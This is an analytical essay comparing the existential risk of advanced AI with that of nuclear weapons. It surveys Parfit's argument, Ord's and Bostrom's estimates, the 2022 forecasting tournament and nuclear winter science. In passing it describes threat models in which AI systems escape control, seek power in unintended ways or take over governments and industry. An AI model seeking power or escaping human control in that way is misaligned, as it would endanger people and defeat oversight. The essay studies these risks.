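# Why AI risk advocates rank nuclear weapons below AI

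## What is being ranked, and by what measure

Many people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) think its most advanced forms threaten human survival more than nuclear weapons do. They worry mainly about superintelligence, an AI system that would outperform humans at nearly every mental task, which nobody has yet built. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. Luisa Rodriguez, who researches recovery from disasters, recalled in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021) that about a third of the population there died. No AI system has caused comparable harm.

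The ranking has reached national politics. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told CBS News that AI's potential danger is "probably greater than nuclear weapons" (Gulf News, *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*, 2026). A day earlier, President Trump had called the fear that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

### The AI exception

Many people who rank nuclear weapons below AI as a risk are enthusiastic about technology. They think it should generally go ahead, but that advanced AI needs special restraint, a view one can call the AI exception.

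Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the clearest example of setting AI apart by the "scope" of its risk. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say they are not, and that they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics, the augmentation of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even applaud London's coal burning, despite the lung cancer it caused, because industrialisation left the world better off. They argue that a person may risk his own life, and an inventor may risk the lives of customers who understand the danger, but nobody may risk the whole species, least of all in an immature field where the odds are awful.

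Scope alone does not justify ranking AI above nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it, in countries that took no part. Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that AI could kill everyone and a nuclear war could not, or is much less likely to. In the forum discussion of *The technology bucket error*, a commenter similarly asks why AI should be treated as an exception to the general trend of technology being good unless catastrophe from it is probable. That seems fair, since the case for the exception depends on how likely catastrophe is.

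Others arrived at the exception with less theory. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, says he has always been fascinated by technology. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) says he came to fear AI "reluctantly". Weise reports in *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates* that Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joked to the *New York Times* about the irony of an "innovation lover" being scared.

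Truthdig's hostile essay *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares oppose building superintelligence in the near future, but don't oppose superintelligence as such. The bill Sanders announced with Representative Greg Casar goes further and would ban superintelligence permanently.

Not everyone who ranks AI above nuclear weapons has extinction in mind. Gates calls AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near" in an interview reported in Constantin's *'The most dangerous thing'* (2026). On the same day, the Danish daily B.T. headed Panduro's *Bill Gates med ny advarsel* (2026) with the claim that AI makes nuclear weapons look like nothing. Yet when NBC asked Gates whether AI could end all of humanity, he answered that it could drive events that cause a billion deaths, but that it is hard to "get to 100%", according to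 The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction*. He fears people with bad intentions using AI to make a pathogen or cripple an economy. A billion deaths would be the worst event in history, but would leave some seven billion people alive. Whether AI ranks above or below nuclear weapons therefore depends on the measure used.

### Three kinds of disaster

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without necessarily causing extinction. A 2022 forecasting tournament set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. A nuclear war that starved two billion people would qualify, even if the survivors rebuilt within a century.

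Extinction is the death of every human. Rodriguez's example of a cause is an asteroid so large that its effects are equally severe everywhere. Most disasters spare some region, which is enough to prevent extinction. Because nobody could count the last survivors, some surveys use a stand-in, such as a population below 5,000.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. This definition is based on the work of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, who defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts Ord's definition and traces the academic field back to a 2002 article by Nick Bostrom. If AI systems permanently took control of the world's governments and industry, that would count as an existential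 catastrophe even if nobody died.

The last two categories are easily confused, and the confusion tends to enlarge the figures for AI. Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 5% therefore includes outcomes in which humanity survives but is permanently disempowered. A table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) presents Ord's estimates, including about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, as chances of "human extinction", though Ord's definition is wider. Permanent disempowerment is easier to imagine as a result of AI than of war, so a comparison that uses the wide definition for AI and the narrow one for nuclear war will favour ranking AI higher even without an argument for doing so.

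### Parfit's comparison

The usual argument for ranking dangers by the chance of extinction, rather than by the more obvious measure of expected deaths, comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks the reader to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Parfit asks which difference is greater, the one between peace and 99% or the one between 99% and 100%.

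With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the last 1% would add another 80 million. Measured by deaths, the difference between peace and 99% is much greater than the difference between 99% and 100%. Parfit thought that most people would consider the first difference greater, but he held that the second is "very much greater".

Parfit's reason is the length of the future. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that billion years were a day, he observes, civilisation so far would fill a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds for five thousand years). A war that kills 99% of people leaves survivors whose descendants could live through the rest of that time, while a war that kills everyone leaves no one to do so.

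Parfit names two groups who would accept this for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would mourn the happiness that never comes about. Others care mainly about what people achieve in science, in art and in building a just world. They would mourn the loss of future achievements, since the highest would probably have come in later centuries.

Not everyone agrees that killing all of humanity would be vastly worse than killing 99% of it. Rendall, a scholar at the University of Nottingham, cites an estimate that it would be roughly a million times worse, counting the people who would never live, and then asks why anyone should think so. A person who is never born does not suffer from it, and many philosophers doubt that one can wrong somebody who will never exist. A reader who gives no weight to merely possible people or to unfinished achievements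 has little reason to treat the last 1% as special. For that reader, expected deaths are the right measure, and much of the case for ranking AI first no longer applies.

Parfit's answer also assumes that the survivors would recover. If they died out or never rebuilt, most of humanity's future would be lost, and a war that killed 99% of people would not be so much better than one that killed everyone. Wiblin and Harris say that whether survivors would recover is an obvious question that very few people have spent serious time on.

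The measure that now ranks nuclear weapons below AI began as an argument about how bad nuclear weapons were. Parfit devised the comparison for nuclear weapons, and in 1984 he believed that humanity had become able to destroy itself with them. McMahan (1986), writing on the ethics of nuclear deterrence, called the effects on future generations perhaps the most important reason why the Cold War choice of "red or dead" was too narrow.

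### The product

If extinction is what counts, a danger's place in the ranking depends on two numbers multiplied together:

*extinction risk = chance of the event × conditional extinction probability*

The conditional extinction probability is the chance that everyone dies if the war or the AI disaster happens. Here are two invented dangers over one century, in a world of eight billion people. For simplicity, the AI disaster kills either everyone or nobody.

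| | War | Machine disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 20% | 1% |
| Average deaths if it happens | 4 billion | 800 million |
| Conditional extinction probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 8 million |
| Extinction risk | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The nuclear war has a hundred times the expected deaths of the AI disaster. The AI disaster is one-twentieth as likely to happen, but it carries five times the extinction risk.

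The war accounts for 792 million more expected deaths among people now living, while the machine disaster carries an extra 0.0008 chance of losing the future. The two balance when the lost future is worth 990 billion lives (792 million divided by 0.0008). Eight billion births a century for a billion years would make 80 quadrillion lives, about eighty thousand times that. Someone who accepts Parfit's answer in full can therefore ignore expected deaths almost entirely when ranking dangers, but someone who thinks humanity has only a few thousand years left, or who discounts distant lives steeply, still has to count them.

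The table's ranking also depends heavily on the probability that the war, if it happened, would cause extinction. Raising that probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would make the war's extinction risk 1 in 500 and put the war ahead on both measures. Much of the dispute over nuclear weapons is about this probability.

"Nuclear war" covers everything from a single bomb to the firing of whole arsenals. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) cites the view that civilisation could readily withstand the small end of that range, while the large end might bring it down. Counting a single bomb as a nuclear war makes nuclear war more likely but makes extinction less likely if one occurs. The product of these two probabilities stays the same as long as both refer to the same set of wars. Multiplying the chance of any nuclear use by the lethality of an all-out exchange overestimates the risk.

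The two risks are also hard to rank because they overlap. AI could set off a nuclear war, a route that ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) lists alongside engineered disease. A war between great powers could also push governments to build more dangerous technology in a hurry. Ord calls such a war a risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. An estimate can count a nuclear war started by an AI system as either an AI risk or a nuclear risk, and people who publish estimates do not always disclose which they chose.

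### The 2023 statement

The best-known public document to list AI and nuclear war together does not rank them. In a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, said that the world should treat the prevention of human extinction by AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave nuclear war and pandemics as examples. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

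The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* places AI "alongside" nuclear war without ranking the two. Someone could have signed it in good conscience whether they thought AI was ten times less likely than nuclear war to end humanity or a hundred times more likely. In the introduction, the Center explains that it kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the signatures would make it common knowledge how many experts took those risks seriously.

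The statement was soon described in stronger terms than it had used. The Center headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported in the *New York Times* that the signatories wanted AI considered a risk "on a par with" nuclear wars. Both phrases suggest that somebody had measured the two risks and found them equal, but none of the more than 350 signatories had to give a number. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the statement more carefully, as a reason to take the experts' warnings seriously.

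### Three claims that run together

A person who calls AI worse than nuclear weapons may mean that AI is more likely to end humanity. That is a claim about the product above, and it requires a figure, or at least a range, for both AI and nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans over the next decade at more than 10%, according to NDTV (2026). That estimate covers only AI, so it doesn't rank the two risks.

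The speaker may instead mean that AI is harder to control. NDTV opens the same report by asking whether superintelligence poses a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons, and says that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, thinks it does. But the remark it quotes from him is that we know how to control nuclear weapons (a contested claim) and do not yet know how to control AI. Coxon also believes that AI could kill everyone, but this does not follow from his remark about control. For example, we cannot control the weather, but it will not end humanity. To get from "hard to control" to "likely to kill everyone", one has to add that somebody will build the system, that it will escape control, and that it will then have both the means and some reason to kill everyone. Advocates think these extra steps are plausible only for AI because warheads cannot choose.

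"Control" can also refer to the government's expertise in a technology. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), Gates says the government had plenty of people who understood rockets and nuclear weapons from the inside, but is "playing catch-up" on AI. Hiring could fix a shortage of expertise, but it would not by itself make a superintelligent system obey anyone.

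The remaining claim is that AI deserves more marginal effort, meaning that the next dollar or working year would do more good there. This does not follow from the size of the risk. In another invented example, a billion dollars could remove either one hundredth of a 1 in 1,000 risk or one ten-thousandth of a 1 in 100 risk. The money would do ten times as much good against the smaller risk. AI might also deserve the next dollar even if it were the lesser danger, provided that few people work on it and cheap precautions remain untried. When Gates says that addressing AI's risks should be "the world's top priority", he is making a claim about effort. So was Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, when he asked in 2023 for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Asking for equal effort does not imply a view on which danger is greater.

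Advocates also differ over how far apart the two risks are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence, if anyone builds it soon, to kill everyone, so they rank nuclear war far below it. Sanders says "probably". Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for years against reckless AI development, has been far less willing to rank nuclear weapons lower. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), he argued that no country can ethically hold more than 200 nuclear weapons, because that number may already be enough to cause a catastrophic global cold spell and any more "merely jeopardizes the future of humanity for no good reason". He said only two things about AI in that essay, that nobody yet knew how it would change the odds and that it might make them worse.

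## The estimates: Bostrom, Ord and the 2022 forecasting tournament

The academic study of existential risk began with a list that ranked nuclear war above AI. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed the ways intelligent life on Earth might end suddenly and tried to put them in rough order of probability. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, meaning bacteria-sized, self-replicating robots that could eat or poison the living world. Nuclear holocaust was second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down was third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth, just ahead of engineered viruses and well ahead of asteroids.

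Bostrom gave no percentages and said he meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion. To justify placing nuclear war so high, he argued only that nobody could be sure humanity would survive an all-out war. Scientists understood the climatic effects poorly, future arms races might produce larger arsenals than the Cold War had, and survivors living in stone-age conditions might be no hardier than any other species. These are reasons to think the probability of extinction is above zero, but they don't show that it is high.

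The list also leaves out part of Bostrom's worry about AI, because it covers only sudden extinction, which he called a "bang". Superintelligence also appears among his "shrieks", futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a sliver of what it could have. A superintelligence might take over and pursue faulty goals, or the few people who controlled it might impose their values on everyone. He thought shrieks had substantial probability. Nuclear war could also cause civilisation to collapse and never recover, but he considered such outcomes much less likely than bangs. He never combined these risks into a total for each danger, so we can't tell which he would have ranked higher, though he did call nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the 21st century.

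### The Oxford poll of 2008

Six years later, in July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave numerical best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) collected them in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median answers for nuclear war and AI were as follows.

| Before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
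|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The median probability for nuclear war is three times that for AI at a million deaths and twice at a billion, but at extinction the AI median is five times the nuclear one. The AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are identical, as if any AI catastrophe that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone. For nuclear war, the same comparison gives about a one in ten chance of extinction.

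The median estimate for extinction through all wars was 4%, four times the estimate for nuclear war alone. Apparently the participants expected the deadliest wars of the century to involve non-nuclear weapons. They put the risk from nanotechnology weapons at 5%, the same as for AI.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, which would have raised the medians if some of them meant zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also more likely than most to expect a catastrophe. Although AI had the higher figure, participants' advice about it was no clearer. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten humanity's existence. On emerging technologies such as AI and nanotechnology, some wanted to avoid funding the work, while others wanted a crash programme to get the technology into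 the right hands.

### Ord's hundred to one

Advocates most often quote the figures in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

Ord started with AI researchers' view that machines had roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He thought it would not be very surprising if such machines, rather than humans, then shaped the future. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once such machines exist. He doubted that even a severe nuclear winter would destroy countries such as New Zealand.

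Ord asked readers to trust his figures only to the nearest order of magnitude, since each could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. If the AI figure is three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, the ratio falls to about 11 to 1. If the errors are reversed, it rises to 900 to 1. AI ranks above nuclear war in both cases, but this assumes that both estimates are within a factor of three of the true risk.

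Other people's figures fall well outside that range. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates of the risk of extinction or similar outcomes from nuclear war over roughly a century, which ran from 0.005% to 1.58%, about a 300-fold spread. Hadshar, who wrote up the institute's work on AI, made a similar list for AI that ran from 0.0005% to Ord's own 10%, a 20,000-fold spread. Ord's ratio is so large partly because it compares the highest figure on the AI list with one from the lower half of the nuclear list.

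Some people have tried to build an AI estimate out of smaller judgements. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, considered the period up to 2070 and multiplied four probabilities, each assuming that the steps before it had come true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of the dangerous kind (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
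- Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause very large damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth (65%).

The product is about 14%, and his figure for the worst outcome was 5%. This method makes it easier to see where a critic disagrees, but the result is still sensitive to the figures used. Someone who thought each of the four figures was 15 percentage points too high would get about 4%.

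### How the tournament worked

In 2022 the institute tried to improve on individual guesses by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people, 80 of them experts in various fields and 89 of them superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. (Hadshar reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the main questions, so there must have been more than 80.) The tournament ran from June to the end of October, just before the release of ChatGPT.

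Over four stages, the participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams that shared evidence and argued. Each team summarized the main reasons its members had given. The medians below come from the final stage, after participants had had a chance to persuade one another.

The tournament used the 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. Neither measure covers permanent disempowerment, which Ord's estimates include. The tournament's test for AI was therefore stricter than Ord's, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Its nuclear questions covered bombs used by terrorists as well as by states, but not reactor accidents, weapons tests or dirty bombs (ordinary explosives that scatter radioactive material).

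It is difficult to pay people for accurate forecasts of human extinction, because nobody could collect a prize for predicting it correctly and survival would hardly distinguish one forecaster from another. Suppose one person gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.38%. If humanity survives to 2100, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 97% and the second 99.62%, so the evidence would favour the second by a factor of only 1.03.

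The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for all forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. The organisers also offered prizes for well-argued rationales and money for persuading others. Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for knowing what their colleagues think, so it rewards accuracy only if those colleagues are roughly right. Hadshar says there is evidence linking high reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but that nobody knows whether the link holds over decades.

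Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that after four months of discussion neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views.

### The results

These are the median forecasts for 2100. "Domain experts" means nuclear experts in the nuclear column and AI experts in the AI column.

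| By 2100 | Nuclear weapons | AI | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, domain experts | 8% | 12% | AI, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% | Nuclear, by 1.9 to 1 |
| Extinction, domain experts | 0.55% | 3% | AI, by 5.5 to 1 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.38% | AI, by 5.1 to 1 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Which danger they ranked higher therefore depended on the number of deaths, as it did for the participants in Oxford.

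The experts' extinction figures are between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear weapons, so the two groups arrive at nearly the same ratio between the two risks despite being far apart on their level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that estimates were highly correlated across topics, so people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how dangerous the world is in general, which affects the individual probabilities more than the ranking.

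The tournament only partly confirmed Ord's ranking. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks, but their ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk differ by a factor of about 20. Ord's ratio is 100 to 1, and the superforecasters' is 5 to 1. They disagree almost entirely about AI. Ord's nuclear estimate of 0.1% is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, but his AI estimate is 26 times theirs.

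The ranking also depends on the date. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%), while the two risks tied at 0.02% among the two groups of experts. For extinction by 2050, superforecasters rated AI three times as likely a cause as nuclear weapons, and experts rated it about nine times as likely. So in 2022, even people who ranked AI as the greater extinction risk over the century did not rank it above nuclear weapons for the next few years.

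Small differences between such low probabilities matter. In a world of eight billion people, an increase from 0.074% to 0.38% adds about 24 million expected deaths, even without counting anyone born later.

The organisers also asked participants how they would allocate an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers, and both groups gave the largest share to AI. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI when asked to divide $50 billion among these dangers in an imagined world that was spending nothing on any of them. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin but should receive less than nuclear risk overall.

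### From catastrophe to extinction

Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity would kill nearly everyone.

| Given a catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 6.9% (1 in 15) | 25% (1 in 4) |
| Superforecasters | 1.9% (1 in 54) | 18% (1 in 6) |

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about half as likely as a nuclear one, but nearly ten times as likely to cause extinction if it happened. Together, these estimates make extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. They ranked AI first for extinction only because they expected more people to survive a nuclear catastrophe.

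The teams' written arguments fit this pattern. Many forecasters thought it would be hard for nuclear weapons to kill even 10% of humanity without a huge number of strikes on cities or a severe nuclear winter, and they disagreed about how bad a nuclear winter would be. Killing everyone looked harder still, since a war between great powers would mainly affect the Northern Hemisphere and nobody would target the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Sceptics about AI risk similarly argued that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. More worried forecasters answered that an AI might not need to hunt anyone down. It might use up resources that people need to live, or change the environment for its own purposes, for example by cooling the planet, until humans could no longer survive.

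These percentages apply only if a catastrophe occurs, and not every nuclear war would cause one, so the chance of extinction given a nuclear war of any size must be lower than 1 in 54 on the superforecasters' figures.

They are also ratios of medians, which can differ a good deal from what any forecaster believes. Here are three invented forecasters:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
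|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Ben | 4% | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Carla | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

The median for catastrophe is 4% (Ben's) and the median for extinction is 0.1% (Carla's). Dividing the second by the first gives 2.5%, which matches none of the three forecasters' views and is two and a half times the true median of the last column. With 88 forecasters the problem is usually milder, but it remains. It is worse when comparing AI with nuclear weapons among domain experts, because the two figures come from different people, and no single expert may have believed that AI was 5.5 times as great a risk as nuclear weapons.

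### Who was answering

Only 13 nuclear experts answered the main nuclear questions, so their median is one person's answer, the seventh when ranked. Their figure for extinction (0.55%) was nearly three times that of experts from other fields (0.19%), although both groups gave 8% for catastrophe. People may choose a field because they already think it dangerous, or they may know something that outsiders don't. The same could be true of the AI experts, who gave 3% for AI. The estimated extinction risk from AI is 5.5 times the nuclear risk if both figures come from each field's own experts, and about 16 times if the nuclear figure comes from the outsiders.

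The tournament also included a small group of general experts on existential risk. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war was 0.7%, higher than the nuclear specialists' median. This counts against the suspicion that these experts rank AI first because they dismiss nuclear war.

A related suspicion is that the experts' forecasts were skewed by their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been concerned with AI. One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the finding that about 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The commenter had expected these ties to produce low nuclear figures, and was surprised that the experts' nuclear figure, 0.55%, was more than five times Ord's estimate. Vasco Grilo, an analyst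 who has studied the question, puts nuclear extinction far lower than any of these groups did. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed through months of argument about extinction may be unusually open to the idea that it could happen.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was among those more worried about AI, had a different complaint. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes him at length. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. He says that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he could not get them to look closely because the discussion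 was spread over so many questions. His account suggests why four months of argument changed so little, though he saw only a small part of the tournament.

Another reason forecasters had trouble with the nuclear questions is that no nuclear catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, has ever happened. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some participants used the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb. If something has not happened in *n* trials, one can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear catastrophe give an upper limit of 3.9% a year. A risk that high every year would make a catastrophe about 95% likely by 2100, so the historical record alone rules out very little. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons or tried to allow for the near misses of the Cold War. One team noted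 that different starting points changed the answer by a factor of ten or more.

Members of the public gave much higher figures than the specialists. In a survey of 478 people, the Forecasting Research Institute found a median of 10% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2% for nuclear extinction. These numbers deserve little weight, because the public's extinction estimates fell about a millionfold when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of unlikely events as a guide. An employee of the institute told worried commenters that the experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, because they had firmer prior views or more practice with probabilities. That seems plausible, though the tournament did not test it. If asking for percentages does inflate estimates of very small probabilities, the nuclear extinction estimate may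 be more inflated than the AI one because it is smaller, and AI's real lead among these forecasters would then be larger than five to one.

### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and domain experts both badly underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

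The experts did better on AI progress, but that is weak grounds for raising the AI figures or trusting the experts more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Participants were also too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate progress in every field. Most importantly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk.

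Expecting faster AI progress raises someone's estimate of extinction risk only if they think advanced AI would be dangerous. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. That would be about 14 times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons, but it also means most of them expected humanity to survive such AI at least until 2100.

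Astral Codex Ten roughly updated the 2022 figures. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. If the superforecasters had raised theirs in the same proportion, their 2.13% would have become about 5%, above their 4% for nuclear weapons. AI would then have come first at both thresholds. Alexander doubted that they would revise by that much, since most participants had already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what it would do. The institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and they mostly kept their answers.

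Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results, he lowered it to between 20% and 25%. His estimate remained several times higher than any of the tournament's medians because he found the arguments he had seen from its participants weak.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI, to find the questions that divided them. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These figures are only loosely comparable with the tournament's, because existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. The sceptics' figure is less than twice the 0.074% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for nuclear extinction, and the worried group's is about 270 times as high.

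## Nuclear winter: could a nuclear war kill everyone?

People who rank nuclear weapons below AI usually accept that a nuclear war could kill billions, but they doubt it could kill everyone. Whether they are right depends less on the explosions than on how much smoke the war would produce and how much food survivors would have.

### Blast and fallout

The world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review ordered by the US Congress. Suppose each one exploded over land with the force of 100,000 tonnes of TNT (100 kilotons) and wrecked most houses across 30 square kilometres, with no overlap. The total area affected would be 375,000 square kilometres, which is about the area of Japan and a quarter of 1% of the Earth's land.

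The share of people killed would be far larger than the share of land hit, because people are concentrated in cities. In one scenario that climate scientists use, 4,400 weapons of this size hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the explosions kill about 360 million people. No event in history has killed so many people so quickly, but this is about 5% of humanity, half the 10% that the 2022 tournament required for a catastrophe.

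Fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind of an explosion, reaches many more people. But its radiation weakens about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so most of the danger comes early and near the targets. According to a 1983 estimate for a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons), people in the northern mid-latitudes, far from any target, would receive up to 50 rads from outside the body and at least as much again from what they ate and breathed. A dose of roughly 400 rads within a few days kills about half of those who get no treatment. Cancer would cause more deaths over the following decades. An estimate reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* puts cancer deaths inside the United States at between 1 and 5.5 million after an attack of 6,500 megatons. Those figures are based on Cold War arsenals, whereas the largest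 war that the National Academies now consider plausible totals about 815 megatons.

### The 1983 hypothesis

Nuclear winter is therefore the main way a nuclear war could cause extinction, because it would reach countries that no bomb had hit. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires produce soot. Hot air carries some of the soot into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight, so the ground cools, crops fail and people starve.

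In *Nuclear winter* (1983), Turco, Toon and colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, simulated this sequence with models they had built to study volcanic eruptions. For many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, they found that average light could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could reach −15 to −25°C. Even 100 megatons exploded over major cities might bring months of frost.

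"Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions", published in *Science*, was more careful about extinction than its reputation suggests. The abstract calls the results "necessarily imprecise" and concludes that cold, darkness and radioactivity could pose a serious threat to human survivors. NASA's record of the paper includes a blunter summary, which says that many species, "including humans, may not survive the war". In a separate essay, Sagan (1983) wrote of a possible "global climatic catastrophe" and argued that the arsenals would have to shrink to a small percentage of their size to rule it out.

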